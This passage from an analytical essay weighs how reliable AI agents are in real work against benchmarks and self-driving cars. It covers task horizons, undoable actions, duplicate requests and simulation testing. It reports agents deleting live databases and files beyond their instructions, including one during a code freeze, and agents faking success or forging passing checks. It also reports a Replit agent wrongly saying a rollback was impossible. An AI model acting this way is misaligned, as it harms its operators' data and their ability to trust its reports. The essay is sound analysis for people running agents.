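The uncertain cases could matter a lot. If the classifier could not judge a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, a success rate of 46% on the rest would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 35%, if all the uncertain tasks had failed, and 60%, if they had all succeeded. A classifier that reads only the record would also count a wrong result as a success if the error was too subtle for researchers to notice.

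As long as these problems stay the same from month to month, they affect the level of the measured success rate more than its trend. But they might change. For example, if agents had become better at writing convincing reports of unfinished work, the measured rate would rise without any gain in reliability.

### Did the agents improve, or did the tasks change?

The researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. OpenAI's September report describes a large increase in the use of agents to monitor training runs, the kind of work agents later did best. Suppose agents' success rates stayed fixed at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for inference coding. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of a workload made up of those two, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

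A change of this kind could explain part of the rise but probably not all of it. Suppose inference code is the agents' weakest area, and its October success rate of 25% also holds for two-to-four-hour tasks. Then the October agents would have succeeded at 25% of their tasks even if every task had been inference code. In March, agents succeeded at 23% of the researchers' ordinary mix of work.

Researchers may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves and how to phrase the ones they hand over. Fortune (2026) noted in September that a few of OpenAI's staff seemed comfortable running many agents, while most used them more sparingly and hesitantly. As the hesitant ones gain experience, success rates could rise even with the same model. This is still a gain in reliability for an operator, whose own staff could learn the same habits, but forecasters can't expect it to continue once everyone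 has learned them.

Heavy spending on computing could also have helped. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. By November, according to Udinmwen, top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. An agent with enough computing to try five approaches and test each one will succeed more often than an agent that tries once, but few companies would spend that much on a routine migration.

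But OpenAI also reports that researchers gave agents higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length corrects for the longer ones, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers gave agents harder three-hour tasks in October than in March, the agents improved by more than the table shows.

We cannot tell which of these effects was larger. But success rose in both length bands at the same time, and METR found similar growth on tasks that OpenAI did not select. By far the simplest explanation for both findings is that the agents really improved.

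### Naam's case that real work lags far behind the tests

The writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's figures should change how people read METR's graph. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that ordinary work is much messier than any benchmark. Test designers need tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut ones. METR accepts much of this. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work, and it has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

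Naam compares 80% horizons on benchmarks and in real work. For benchmarks, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, and converts each model's score into the horizon METR would be expected to find. For real work, he uses OpenAI's report and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

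He also estimates that the best models' benchmark horizon had reached 26.7 hours by September 1. That is 133 times his central estimate of the real 80% horizon at OpenAI, or about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, or about nine minutes.

OpenAI's percentages make the 12-minute figure plausible. If tasks in the two bands take three and six hours on average, METR's type of curve, drawn through the October success rates of 46% and 35%, gives a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of 17 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same points, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, gives the same 50% horizon and an 80% horizon of 10 minutes.

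The table brings these estimates together.

| Source | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 12 hours | A little over 1 hour |
| METR, GPT-6 Astra (November) | About 40 hours | Perhaps 4 to 10 hours |
| OpenAI's researchers (October) | About 2.3 hours | 10 to 17 minutes |
| Google's staff, by Naam's estimate | – | 9 minutes |

Naam lists three objections from readers, one of which is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. This objection has some force against his largest ratios, because the 26.7-hour figure is converted from other benchmarks and looks too long. METR's own results suggest an 80% horizon of four to ten hours for GPT-6 Astra, released later in the year or at about the same time. That would reduce the gap with OpenAI from 133-fold to between 20-fold and 50-fold, which is still very large. Naam's figure of 33 for the same models falls within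 that range.

Other readers suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam's argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he criticizes for publishing less than OpenAI. There is some evidence of rapid progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to three times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

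Anthropic would need a lead of about 18 months to explain the 33-fold gap, which is about five doublings at METR's rate. Its published models are not that far ahead. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's previous model on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

One objection is that some of the researchers' tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make a training method work when the method is a bad idea. People have completed most of the tasks in METR's tests, but nobody checks in advance that a research request can succeed. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach the 80% success rate that defines an 80% horizon. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

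Impossible tasks matter much less for the 50% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents would have completed 54% of the feasible tasks in the shorter band and 41% in the longer one. Their 50% horizon would rise from 2.3 hours to about 3.7, which is still less than a tenth of the working-week horizon that METR found. Differences in how people estimated task times could explain some of the remaining gap, since OpenAI's researchers, unlike METR's contractors, know the projects their tasks come from.

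Naam is therefore right about the level, and an operator should expect an agent to manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than in METR's tests. A company that delegated a week of work because of the "40 hours" figure would be badly disappointed. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes a related complaint that people who share the graph online often imply AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff.

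He has weaker evidence for his claim that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. Those four months are a short period, in which METR's trend would predict little more than one doubling. The 80% horizon also lies far outside the range of the two published bands, so its estimated growth depends heavily on the choice of curve. Between March and October, it rose by 30% under METR's type of curve but tripled under the Weibull.

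The 50% horizon is closer to the data and gives a clearer answer. In March it was 37 minutes by the Weibull curve and 54 minutes by METR's. Growth to 2.3 hours in seven months means it doubled every 3.7 to five months, close to METR's 3.6. Agents inside OpenAI were far behind the benchmark but improving at nearly the same rate. If both trends continued, performance on real work would stay about four doublings, or roughly 15 months, behind performance on the tests. That delay would be much shorter than the decade that driverless cars needed.

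That conclusion depends on the gap staying the same size. Naam expects it to widen, and it would if developers kept training on tasks that can be scored automatically while the hardest part of real work could not be. Another year of OpenAI's figures would be a much better test than the first seven months.

### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, whereas the most confident forecasts about self-driving cars were too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would pass about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecast looked much too conservative, and the November update put the horizon at about 40 hours.

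Benjamin Todd, whose extrapolation of METR's trend is among those Naam criticizes, scored many more predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), which covers 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, underestimated progress the most. AI specialists underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were the only group to overestimate it, though slightly. Todd himself guessed that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had solved 94% by September.

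This record is a reason not to assume that a new skeptical forecast is the cautious one, but it is much weaker evidence about reliability. Software can check FrontierMath answers, and a model that solves a problem on one attempt can miss it on the next. Todd also scored forecasts of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which grew much faster than superforecasters expected. That growth shows that customers will pay for AI at its current reliability, often while reviewing its work themselves.

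### Has reliability improved as fast as capability?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to answer this in early 2026. They divided their four parts of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) into twelve measures and applied them to 14 models on two existing benchmarks. They measured robustness by comparing an agent's usual success rate with its success rate after a tool failed or someone reworded the instructions. They measured predictability by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results, which indicates whether an operator could use that confidence to decide which tasks to check.

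They found that large gains in capability had produced only small gains in reliability. But reliability was still rising, and the straight-line projection they rejected would have reached 100% in three years. So their evidence supports slow progress rather than a stall.

The size of the difference also depends on the consistency score, which is (2*p* − 1)² for a success rate of *p*. If an agent's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, its score would fall from 0.16 to zero at 50%, then return to 0.16.

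The company with the migration would much prefer a 70% success rate to 30%, so a flat consistency score could lead it to conclude wrongly that agents have stopped improving. Above 50% success, the two measures rise together, and a consistency score of 0.96 corresponds to about 99% success. The consistency score should therefore become more informative as agents approach the reliability that unattended work requires.

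Robustness is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent completes 90% of migrations when the request uses the standard wording, but 45% when the company words it differently. A better model might complete 96% and 48%, an improvement in both conditions, but rewording the request would still halve its success rate. An operator who tested only the standard wording would expect a 4% failure rate and could get 52%. Neither METR's horizons nor OpenAI's success rates measure robustness separately, although OpenAI's researchers presumably phrase their requests in many ways.

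The results of Rabanser and colleagues also predate most of the progress of 2026. They describe the models Karpathy found inadequate in October 2025 better than the ones he was leaving to work overnight in March 2026. Finding out whether robustness and predictability have since caught up would require running the same twelve measures on models from late 2026.

### From half of all tasks to 99%

OpenAI's figures can be converted into nines of reliability, with some caution. If fatal errors occur at random, an agent that completes 23% of its tasks makes about 1.5 of them per task on average, and one that completes 46% makes about 0.8. In the longer band, the average fell from 2.0 to 1.05. Errors per task fell by nearly half in seven months in both bands. At that rate, a tenfold cut, or one nine, would take about two years, which is within the 20 to 30 months per nine that Karpathy's recollection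 of Tesla implies.

Agents therefore seem to be gaining reliability in real research work about as fast as Tesla's cars did, but from a much lower starting point. To complete 99% of two-to-four-hour tasks, they would have to cut their errors from 0.8 per task to 0.01. At that rate, this would take about four years from October 2026, and reaching 99.9% would take about six.

A company could get there sooner by giving its agent a narrower job. OpenAI's researchers delegate all kinds of work, much of it new, whereas a company might ask its agent to perform the same migration for one customer after another. Faster development would also shorten the wait. But the wait would be longer if each additional nine of reliability takes more work than the last, or if part of the early gain came from researchers choosing easier tasks.

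The success rate inside OpenAI could also level off while agents continue to improve. If 15% of the researchers' requests are impossible, no agent can complete more than 85%. A forecaster would need to know what share of the same requests a skilled researcher could complete, given enough time, before concluding from a flat success rate that agents had stopped improving.

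## Sort an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An operator can tolerate a high failure rate if each failure wastes only the time it takes to start again. A collision can't be undone, so Waymo had to make collisions rare before it removed the safety driver. A programmer can undo a faulty code change in seconds, and if most agent errors are as easy to reverse, companies could leave agents unattended long before they are as reliable as driverless cars.

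The ability to undo errors is the strongest objection to the comparison with driving. An error that the company catches and undoes in time does no more lasting harm than one the agent repairs itself. Undoing nine errors in ten therefore protects as much as adding one nine of reliability, and undoing 99 in 100 protects as much as adding two. At the pace Karpathy recalls from Tesla, two nines take roughly three and a half to five years of development, but a company with good backups and checks might get the same protection this week.

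### What each method restores

**Version control** keeps every saved version of a set of files. If the agent's conversion program turns out to be wrong, a programmer can bring back yesterday's version with one command. But this doesn't undo what the faulty version already did. If it left 4,000 customers out of the new database, they will still be missing.

**Isolated copies** let the agent work on a duplicate of a folder, a database or a whole computer. The company keeps the result if it is good and otherwise discards the duplicate. This protects the original only if the agent cannot get out of the copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. The agent misjudged where the copy ended because of a Windows directory junction,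 a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere look local. Isolation also doesn't contain messages, since an email sent from a test copy still reaches its recipient.

**Database transactions** group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, an agent might move an order by adding it to one table and removing it from another. If the power fails in between, the database cancels the half-finished move. The agent can also cancel the whole group until it issues the commit command, which makes the changes final. A transaction that removes the wrong customers can still commit, and the agent can't cancel it afterward.

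**Staged release** introduces a change to a few customers first. The company might move 1% of its customers to the new system, watch for failed orders, and send them back to the old one if anything goes wrong. This limits how many people an error affects but does not undo what happened to them. It also misses errors that are rare or slow to appear. By the 3/*p* rule, a fault that affects one customer in a thousand has a 5% chance of affecting no one in a trial with 3,000 customers.

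A backup restores data as it stood when the copy was made. If the company backs up its database at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes the database at 3 p.m., thirteen hours of orders are lost. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent cannot delete it. In November 2026, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes while renumbering pages. According to Cross, he recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent couldn't delete them. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data.

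**Compensating actions** offset an earlier action with a new one, as a refund offsets a charge. The refund returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of actions that agents carry out twice, therefore counts a refunded double charge as an error. A correction sent to customers helps only those who read it before acting on the original message. Some losses have no compensating action. A company can replace a leaked password but can't make a leaked Social Security number secret again, and money that an agent has sent to a fraudster is usually gone.

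The harness can also return the agent itself to an earlier point, with the history and plan it had then. Wang and colleagues judged that this would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the problem was a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. A restored agent may also have no record of a payment it already made, and pay again.

### An agent can usually wait

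A car in traffic has only seconds to decide, and stopping can be dangerous, as the Cruise collision showed. An agent that is unsure about step 120 of the migration can wait until morning for an answer, which delays the company by one night.

Waiting also lowers the reliability the agent needs, because if it stops whenever it is unsure, it has to be right only when it is confident. This depends on how well the agent's confidence predicts its errors, which is why Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as part of reliability.

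Some software work is as urgent as driving. An agent responding to an attack on a company's network or trading in a falling market loses something with every minute it waits.

Other tasks can wait only at certain points. In the migration, the agent can stop safely at any time before it switches customers to the new system, although it will have to copy over any orders that arrive in the meantime. If it stops halfway through the switch, some customers will order from the old system and others from the new one, and the two sets of records will increasingly differ until somebody intervenes. The agent should ask its questions before it starts the switch.

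Stopping the agent also doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent. A payment company may process a delayed charge several minutes after the agent has paused.

### The price of an unnoticed error

The database migration shows how much undoing is worth. Suppose the agent makes an error on 1% of its 200 steps. Undoing an error costs $50 if the company catches it in time, and an error that becomes permanent costs $20,000. An error on one of the three irreversible steps is permanent at once. If the company catches a share *c* of the errors on the other 197 steps, its expected loss per migration is

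197 × 0.01 × (*c* × $50 + (1 − *c*) × $20,000) + 3 × 0.01 × $20,000.

| Errors caught on the 197 reversible steps | Cost of undoing them | Loss from missed errors | Loss from the three irreversible steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $39,400 | $600 | $40,000 |
| 90% | $89 | $3,940 | $600 | $4,630 |
| 99% | $98 | $394 | $600 | $1,090 |
| All | $99 | $0 | $600 | $700 |

When a company catches 90% of its errors, the ones it misses account for 85% of the loss. Catching 99% would save $3,540, while making errors free to undo would save only $89. Being able to undo an action therefore helps little if the company doesn't notice the error.

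At a 99% catch rate, more than half of the remaining loss comes from the three irreversible steps. An employee could review those in six minutes, at two minutes each. If that review caught nine errors in ten before the agent acted, the remaining loss would fall from $1,090 to about $550.

A more accurate agent would help even more than better checking, because it would also make fewer errors on the irreversible steps. If it made a tenth as many errors and the catch rate stayed at 90%, the loss would fall to $463. But the company can add a check right away, while it may have to wait years for such an agent.

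The formula slightly overstates the loss because it counts every permanent error separately, but a company can lose its database only once. About one migration in five has at least one permanent error at a 90% catch rate, and about one in twenty does at 99%. If the damage from each migration were capped at $20,000, the expected loss per migration would be about $4,150 at the 90% rate and $1,070 at the 99% rate.

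An error counts as caught only if somebody notices it before it becomes permanent. Given the timings Wang and colleagues found, a typical mistake would not become visible until about step 170. If the agent switches customers over at step 180, many errors will become visible too late.

The company can move that deadline by keeping the old database for another month, so that customers report missing accounts while the original records still exist. If this raises the catch rate from 90% to 99%, the company saves $3,540 per migration, minus the cost of a month's storage. In practice it would save somewhat less, because repairs cost more than $50 once the new system holds orders that the old one lacks.

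### Do agents notice their errors in time?

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on programming, computer-terminal and biology tasks. Human annotators marked the first step in each run that was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. AI judges then read the agent's later reasoning for any sign that it had noticed the mistake.

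After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged the mistake. When they noticed it, it was usually because an error message had appeared. Without a visible fault, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

Agents' recovery from mistakes depended more on automatic feedback than on whether they noticed the mistakes themselves. On programming tasks, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the faults. On terminal tasks, which give less feedback, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Within each kind of task, agents that noticed a mistake recovered at most two percentage points more often than agents that did not. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery directional because the samples were small, but the findings still suggest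 that the company should spend its effort on automatic comparisons of the two databases rather than on asking the agent to check its own work.

A second AI model can also review the agent's work. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed programming runs, but 39% of the runs it flagged were sound. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged less than a third as many sound runs, but it caught only 32% of the failures. If a reviewer caught 82% of individual errors in the migration, the expected loss would be about $7,770, well above the loss at a 90% catch rate. A reviewer that had to decide before the switch would also have less information than these models, which read each run to its end.

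Better reviewers may not need to be large. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their annotations, and it located first mistakes more accurately than much larger general-purpose models. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each terminal task, success rose from 82% to 90%. A company can choose among attempts this way only if the rejected ones have no lasting effects, so this is another benefit of working in isolated copies.

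Some of the damage occurred in runs that appeared successful. A safety audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test still scored the run as solved. Other agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check.

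Such damage was rare in successful runs. Between 3 and 14 of roughly 1,150, or about 1% at most, included a destructive, irreversible action, depending on which AI judge audited them. If each of these runs caused $20,000 in damage, the higher figure would add about $240 to the average cost of a successful run. The programming and terminal runs came from 2025 models, so newer agents may do better. But an operator who checks only the final result will record the destructive runs as successes and learn nothing from them.

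The audit also gives operators reason not to rely on the low average share of irreversible actions, which Anthropic put at 0.8% for its customers' agents. An agent that deletes things to free up space can do much of its harm through those few actions. Blocking a list of dangerous commands isn't enough either, since a search for suspicious keywords would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

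Before an agent can undo an action, it has to determine whether the action happened. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 and the connection fails before a response arrives. The service may have made the charge, or it may never have received the request. If the agent tries again, the customer could pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer might not pay.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by running each task twice under matching conditions, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, the service carried out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. When the fault was added to runs they could otherwise complete, they succeeded in 47%. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of normal runs but recovered in 21% of cases when the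 system repeated the failed request.

Sah and colleagues could vary the timing of the fault on four tasks. On these, the stronger models recovered in 77% of cases if the fault came before anything had changed and in 43% if it came after the change was complete. If the fault came partway through the change, simply retrying never worked. Checking the service's state before retrying raised recovery to 26%, but only because it solved one of the four tasks. In the database task, the interruption left some tables half created, and the agents could not repair them.

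UndoBench tested agents only on faults caused by something outside the agent, so despite its name, it does not show whether agents can undo their own mistakes. It also did not test refunds or restored checkpoints. The low scores partly reflect the rule of repeating a failed request up to three times, which can cause duplicates however capable the model is.

Li let the models decide how to respond, in a simulated set of services for payments, email, databases and other work. The leading models usually checked what had happened before trying again. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they repeated the action in 0.5% of cases. Adding software that automatically repeats failed requests cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%. Operators should therefore turn such software off for actions that are harmful to repeat.

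Checking did not help when the original request was delayed. The agent looked, found no charge and sent a second request, and then the first one arrived. The leading models caused duplicates in 56% of these cases. The newest did better, and GPT-6 Astra caused them in 25%. But when the network delivered a single request twice, all the leading models had duplicates in about 74% of cases, because no error appeared and they had no reason to check.

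Li also proves that no amount of checking can rule out duplicates if a request may be delayed indefinitely. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when its first request is lost, which requires sending a second request in that time. If the first request is delayed by an hour instead, the agent sees the same evidence during those ten minutes, so it still sends a second request and the customer pays twice.

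Waiting longer helps only if the maximum delay is known. In tests where delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of tasks right and took an average of about 50 minutes per task.

An idempotency key works much better. The agent attaches this label to a request so that the service carries it out only once, however many copies arrive. When every service accepted these keys, agents used them in 98% of cases without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The improvement came from changing the services rather than the model, so where duplicates keep agents from working unattended, companies could remove much of the obstacle without waiting for better AI.

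Asking a person also helped. When a service gave the leading models no way to check an action, they referred the problem to a simulated operator in 87% of cases, and duplicates were less than half as common as when the models could check themselves. The operator took 15 minutes to answer, which is usually acceptable for an agent but not for a car in traffic.

These percentages describe what happens after a fault, and neither study measured how often such faults occur in ordinary work. Agents rarely reported the damage, and in 90% of Li's runs with a duplicated action, the agent declared the task complete.

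### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent acted during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing, and despite instructions to get human approval first. It then told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work and that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data.

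The rollback did work, Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback reverses database changes but also discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint. Lemkin recovered his records but lost the time he had spent, and he no longer trusted the product with real work. If he had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand. An agent that wrongly said a deletion could be undone would be more dangerous. Before the agent starts, operators should use the service's documentation and a trial run to find out what they can restore.

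Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. Customers can now restore a live database to an earlier moment, up to 7 days back on one plan and 28 on others (Replit, *Data recovery*). They have to notice an error within that period to undo it this way. Restoring the database does not restore the program that uses it, so customers have to return the program to the same moment separately.

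A similar deletion in April 2026 looked worse at first. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so a single command deleted both. The hosting company, Railway, had disaster backups elsewhere and recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. But the recovery could not undo the 30-hour outage reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

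The agent had used a route that deleted data immediately, although customers who deleted the same data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to every route, Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. That one change made later deletions reversible for all Railway customers, whichever agent they used. Waymo can update every car it runs, but no update will make a collision reversible. Railway's delay protects only stored data, so it would not undo an email to customers or a file leak.

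## Check how much can be practised and tested in simulation

Nobody can take back an email to customers or a leaked file, so an agent has to get such steps right the first time. Simulation could let an agent practise in one afternoon of training on problems that would otherwise come up once in several years of work. It could also let the company count the agent's failures over thousands of runs before release, without harming a customer.

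A simulation must be more realistic to measure an agent's failure rate than to train it. A crude exercise can still teach a useful skill, which the agent can refine on real work. But if the simulated jobs are easier than the real ones, the company will underestimate how often the agent will fail.

### How Waymo simulates traffic

The simplest driving simulator replays a recording. Suppose a car once cut in front of a Waymo taxi, which braked. To find out how a new version of the software would have responded, engineers feed it the recorded camera and lidar data. If the new version swerves instead of braking, the recording stops being useful, because the other cars still move exactly as they did that day. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

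A closed-loop simulation calculates how the surroundings respond to the vehicle's actions. When a simulated taxi swerves, the driver behind it brakes, and the taxi's next camera images show the changed scene. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) described several uses for simulation, including working out how the company's software would have performed in past fatal crashes.

Waymo's latest simulator generates scenes with an AI model that Waymo (2026) built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Methods that reconstruct a street from recorded images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the view from there. The new model can generate those missing views. Engineers can rerun a real drive with a different decision, or use text prompts to add a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way or an elephant.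 Long scenes are harder to generate because quality tends to deteriorate, but Waymo has a more efficient version of the model for them.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the company trains its driving software on these scenes. The software earns rewards and penalties for what it does in the simulator. When the automated critic finds poor driving in the records of real trips, engineers generate better alternatives for the software to learn from. They test the new version in the simulator before it goes on the road.

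The critic has examined tens of billions of simulated miles. That is dozens of times more than the 271 million miles Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and more than the 8.8 billion that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to estimate a death rate precisely. But simulated miles can replace real ones in that calculation only if simulated people step into the road as often as real people do, and in the same ways. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace driverless experience on real roads. Waymo has an interest in saying so because it has the most such experience, but outside research supports the claim.

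### The gap between simulated and real roads

If a simulator's drivers are more considerate than real ones, a car can pass every test and then fail on the road. If the simulator has faults, engineers can waste time on failures that would never happen in reality. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. About three-quarters proposed ways to narrow it, but only 61 used more than one kind of measure, such as comparing both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. The reviewers warn that making a simulated street look more realistic does not by itself make test results more accurate.

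An earlier experiment gives some idea of where the gap comes from. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model car around indoor tracks and repeated the tests with some or all of the parts simulated. Some failures appeared in one kind of test but not another. Simulated camera and lidar data caused more of the differences than simulated steering and braking. Tests on a model car indoors are weak evidence about self-driving taxis, but the result suggests that engineers can simulate how a vehicle moves more easily than what its sensors detect.

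Other road users are also hard to simulate. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points to subtle differences in how people drive and to local traffic culture, both of which can change the outcome of a car's manoeuvre. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) reports a survey of people who test driving systems, in which about half of the follow-up responses said that simulators may miss real conditions.

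Some developers think they have nearly closed the gap between simulation and real driving. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, based on how similarly its software drives in matched real and simulated tests. But matched tests need a real version of each event, and developers can't stage some rare events, such as tornadoes. The score is therefore weakest as evidence about rare events, where simulation is most useful. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to check these simulators "will most certainly lead to deaths".

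On city streets, Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the company's simulator has not prevented safe driving there and has probably helped. But the cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026, despite their many simulated miles.

### Practising on copies of real software

A company that wants its agent to practise migrations can copy its database instead of simulating it, so each command does what it would do in the real system. The company can restore a copy in seconds when the agent finishes with it or ruins it, and can run a thousand copies at once.

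In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, the coding company, say that developers can simulate a coding agent's surroundings much more faithfully than a robot's. They think this is one reason that reinforcement learning has worked so well for code. According to AI Engineer, a conference organiser, Cursor trains its Composer model on the same kind of cloud machines that run its customers' agents.

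Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training. One round, applied to the migration, would go as follows.

1. The training system picks a task, such as moving a particular database.
2. It starts a group of attempts at the task, say eight, each in its own isolated copy and with the tools the finished product will have.
3. The model works through each attempt. Because it chooses its actions partly at random, the eight attempts differ.
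4. Software scores each result, for example by checking whether every record arrived intact.
5. The system compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model, so that actions from the better attempts become more likely and those from the worse ones less likely.

The size and direction of the adjustment depend on the attempt's score minus the group's average. If two of the eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that round.

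This makes rare failures hard to train away through ordinary practice. If the agent fails one migration in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain no failure. But if the trainers break the network connection partway through every attempt, and the agent then fails half the time, more than 99% of groups will contain both successes and failures, and the model will learn from nearly all of them. Waymo simulates trucks driving the wrong way for much the same reason. Cursor does something similar in later training by choosing harder tasks more often.

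The model can also practise avoiding the kind of forgetting that causes problems in long runs. In Cursor's training, the final score for a long attempt also applies to the model's summaries of its own history. If the scoring program checks for unauthorised deletions, a summary that leaves out "ask before deleting anything" will tend to lower the score.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

By the 3/*p* rule, an agent that completes about 3,000 runs without a failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 1,000. If a practice migration takes eight hours, a company with 1,000 copies of its system could finish all 3,000 runs in a day. Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 12.5 years for the equivalent test. The company could also repeat the whole test for each new version of the agent, whereas Waymo cannot drive its old miles again with new software.

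But the result applies only to the kinds of migration tested. Suppose 5% of real databases have an unusual structure that the testers left out, and the agent fails on half of them. It would fail one real migration in 40, which is 25 times the limit the test seemed to establish.

Repeating the same few cases also makes results look more certain than they are. Suppose the company has only 30 databases to copy and runs the agent 100 times on each. If the agent always succeeds on some kinds of database and always fails on others, the company effectively has 30 results rather than 3,000. By the same rule, 30 results with no failures show only that the agent fails on fewer than 10% of databases.

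Testers can cover more situations without writing new tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure how an agent copes when they change the order of the data fields, the format of dates or the names of a tool's settings, but not the meaning of the task. A company could apply such changes automatically to every practice database. These tests would still miss problems that nobody thought of, such as the Windows directory junction that led Claude Code to delete 48,000 files.

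Even with an exact copy of the computer, the assignment may be unrealistic. Cursor compared popular public coding tests with real requests from its own engineers and found that the real requests gave the agent less guidance for more work. The typical real request was 390 characters long and called for changes to 181 lines of code. Requests in the public tests were typically 1,185 to 3,055 characters long and called for changes to seven to ten lines. Cursor also found that public test scores were only loosely related to how useful a model was in practice. Cursor has a commercial interest in promoting its own test, but the gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures supports the same conclusion.

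### How well simulated results predict real ones

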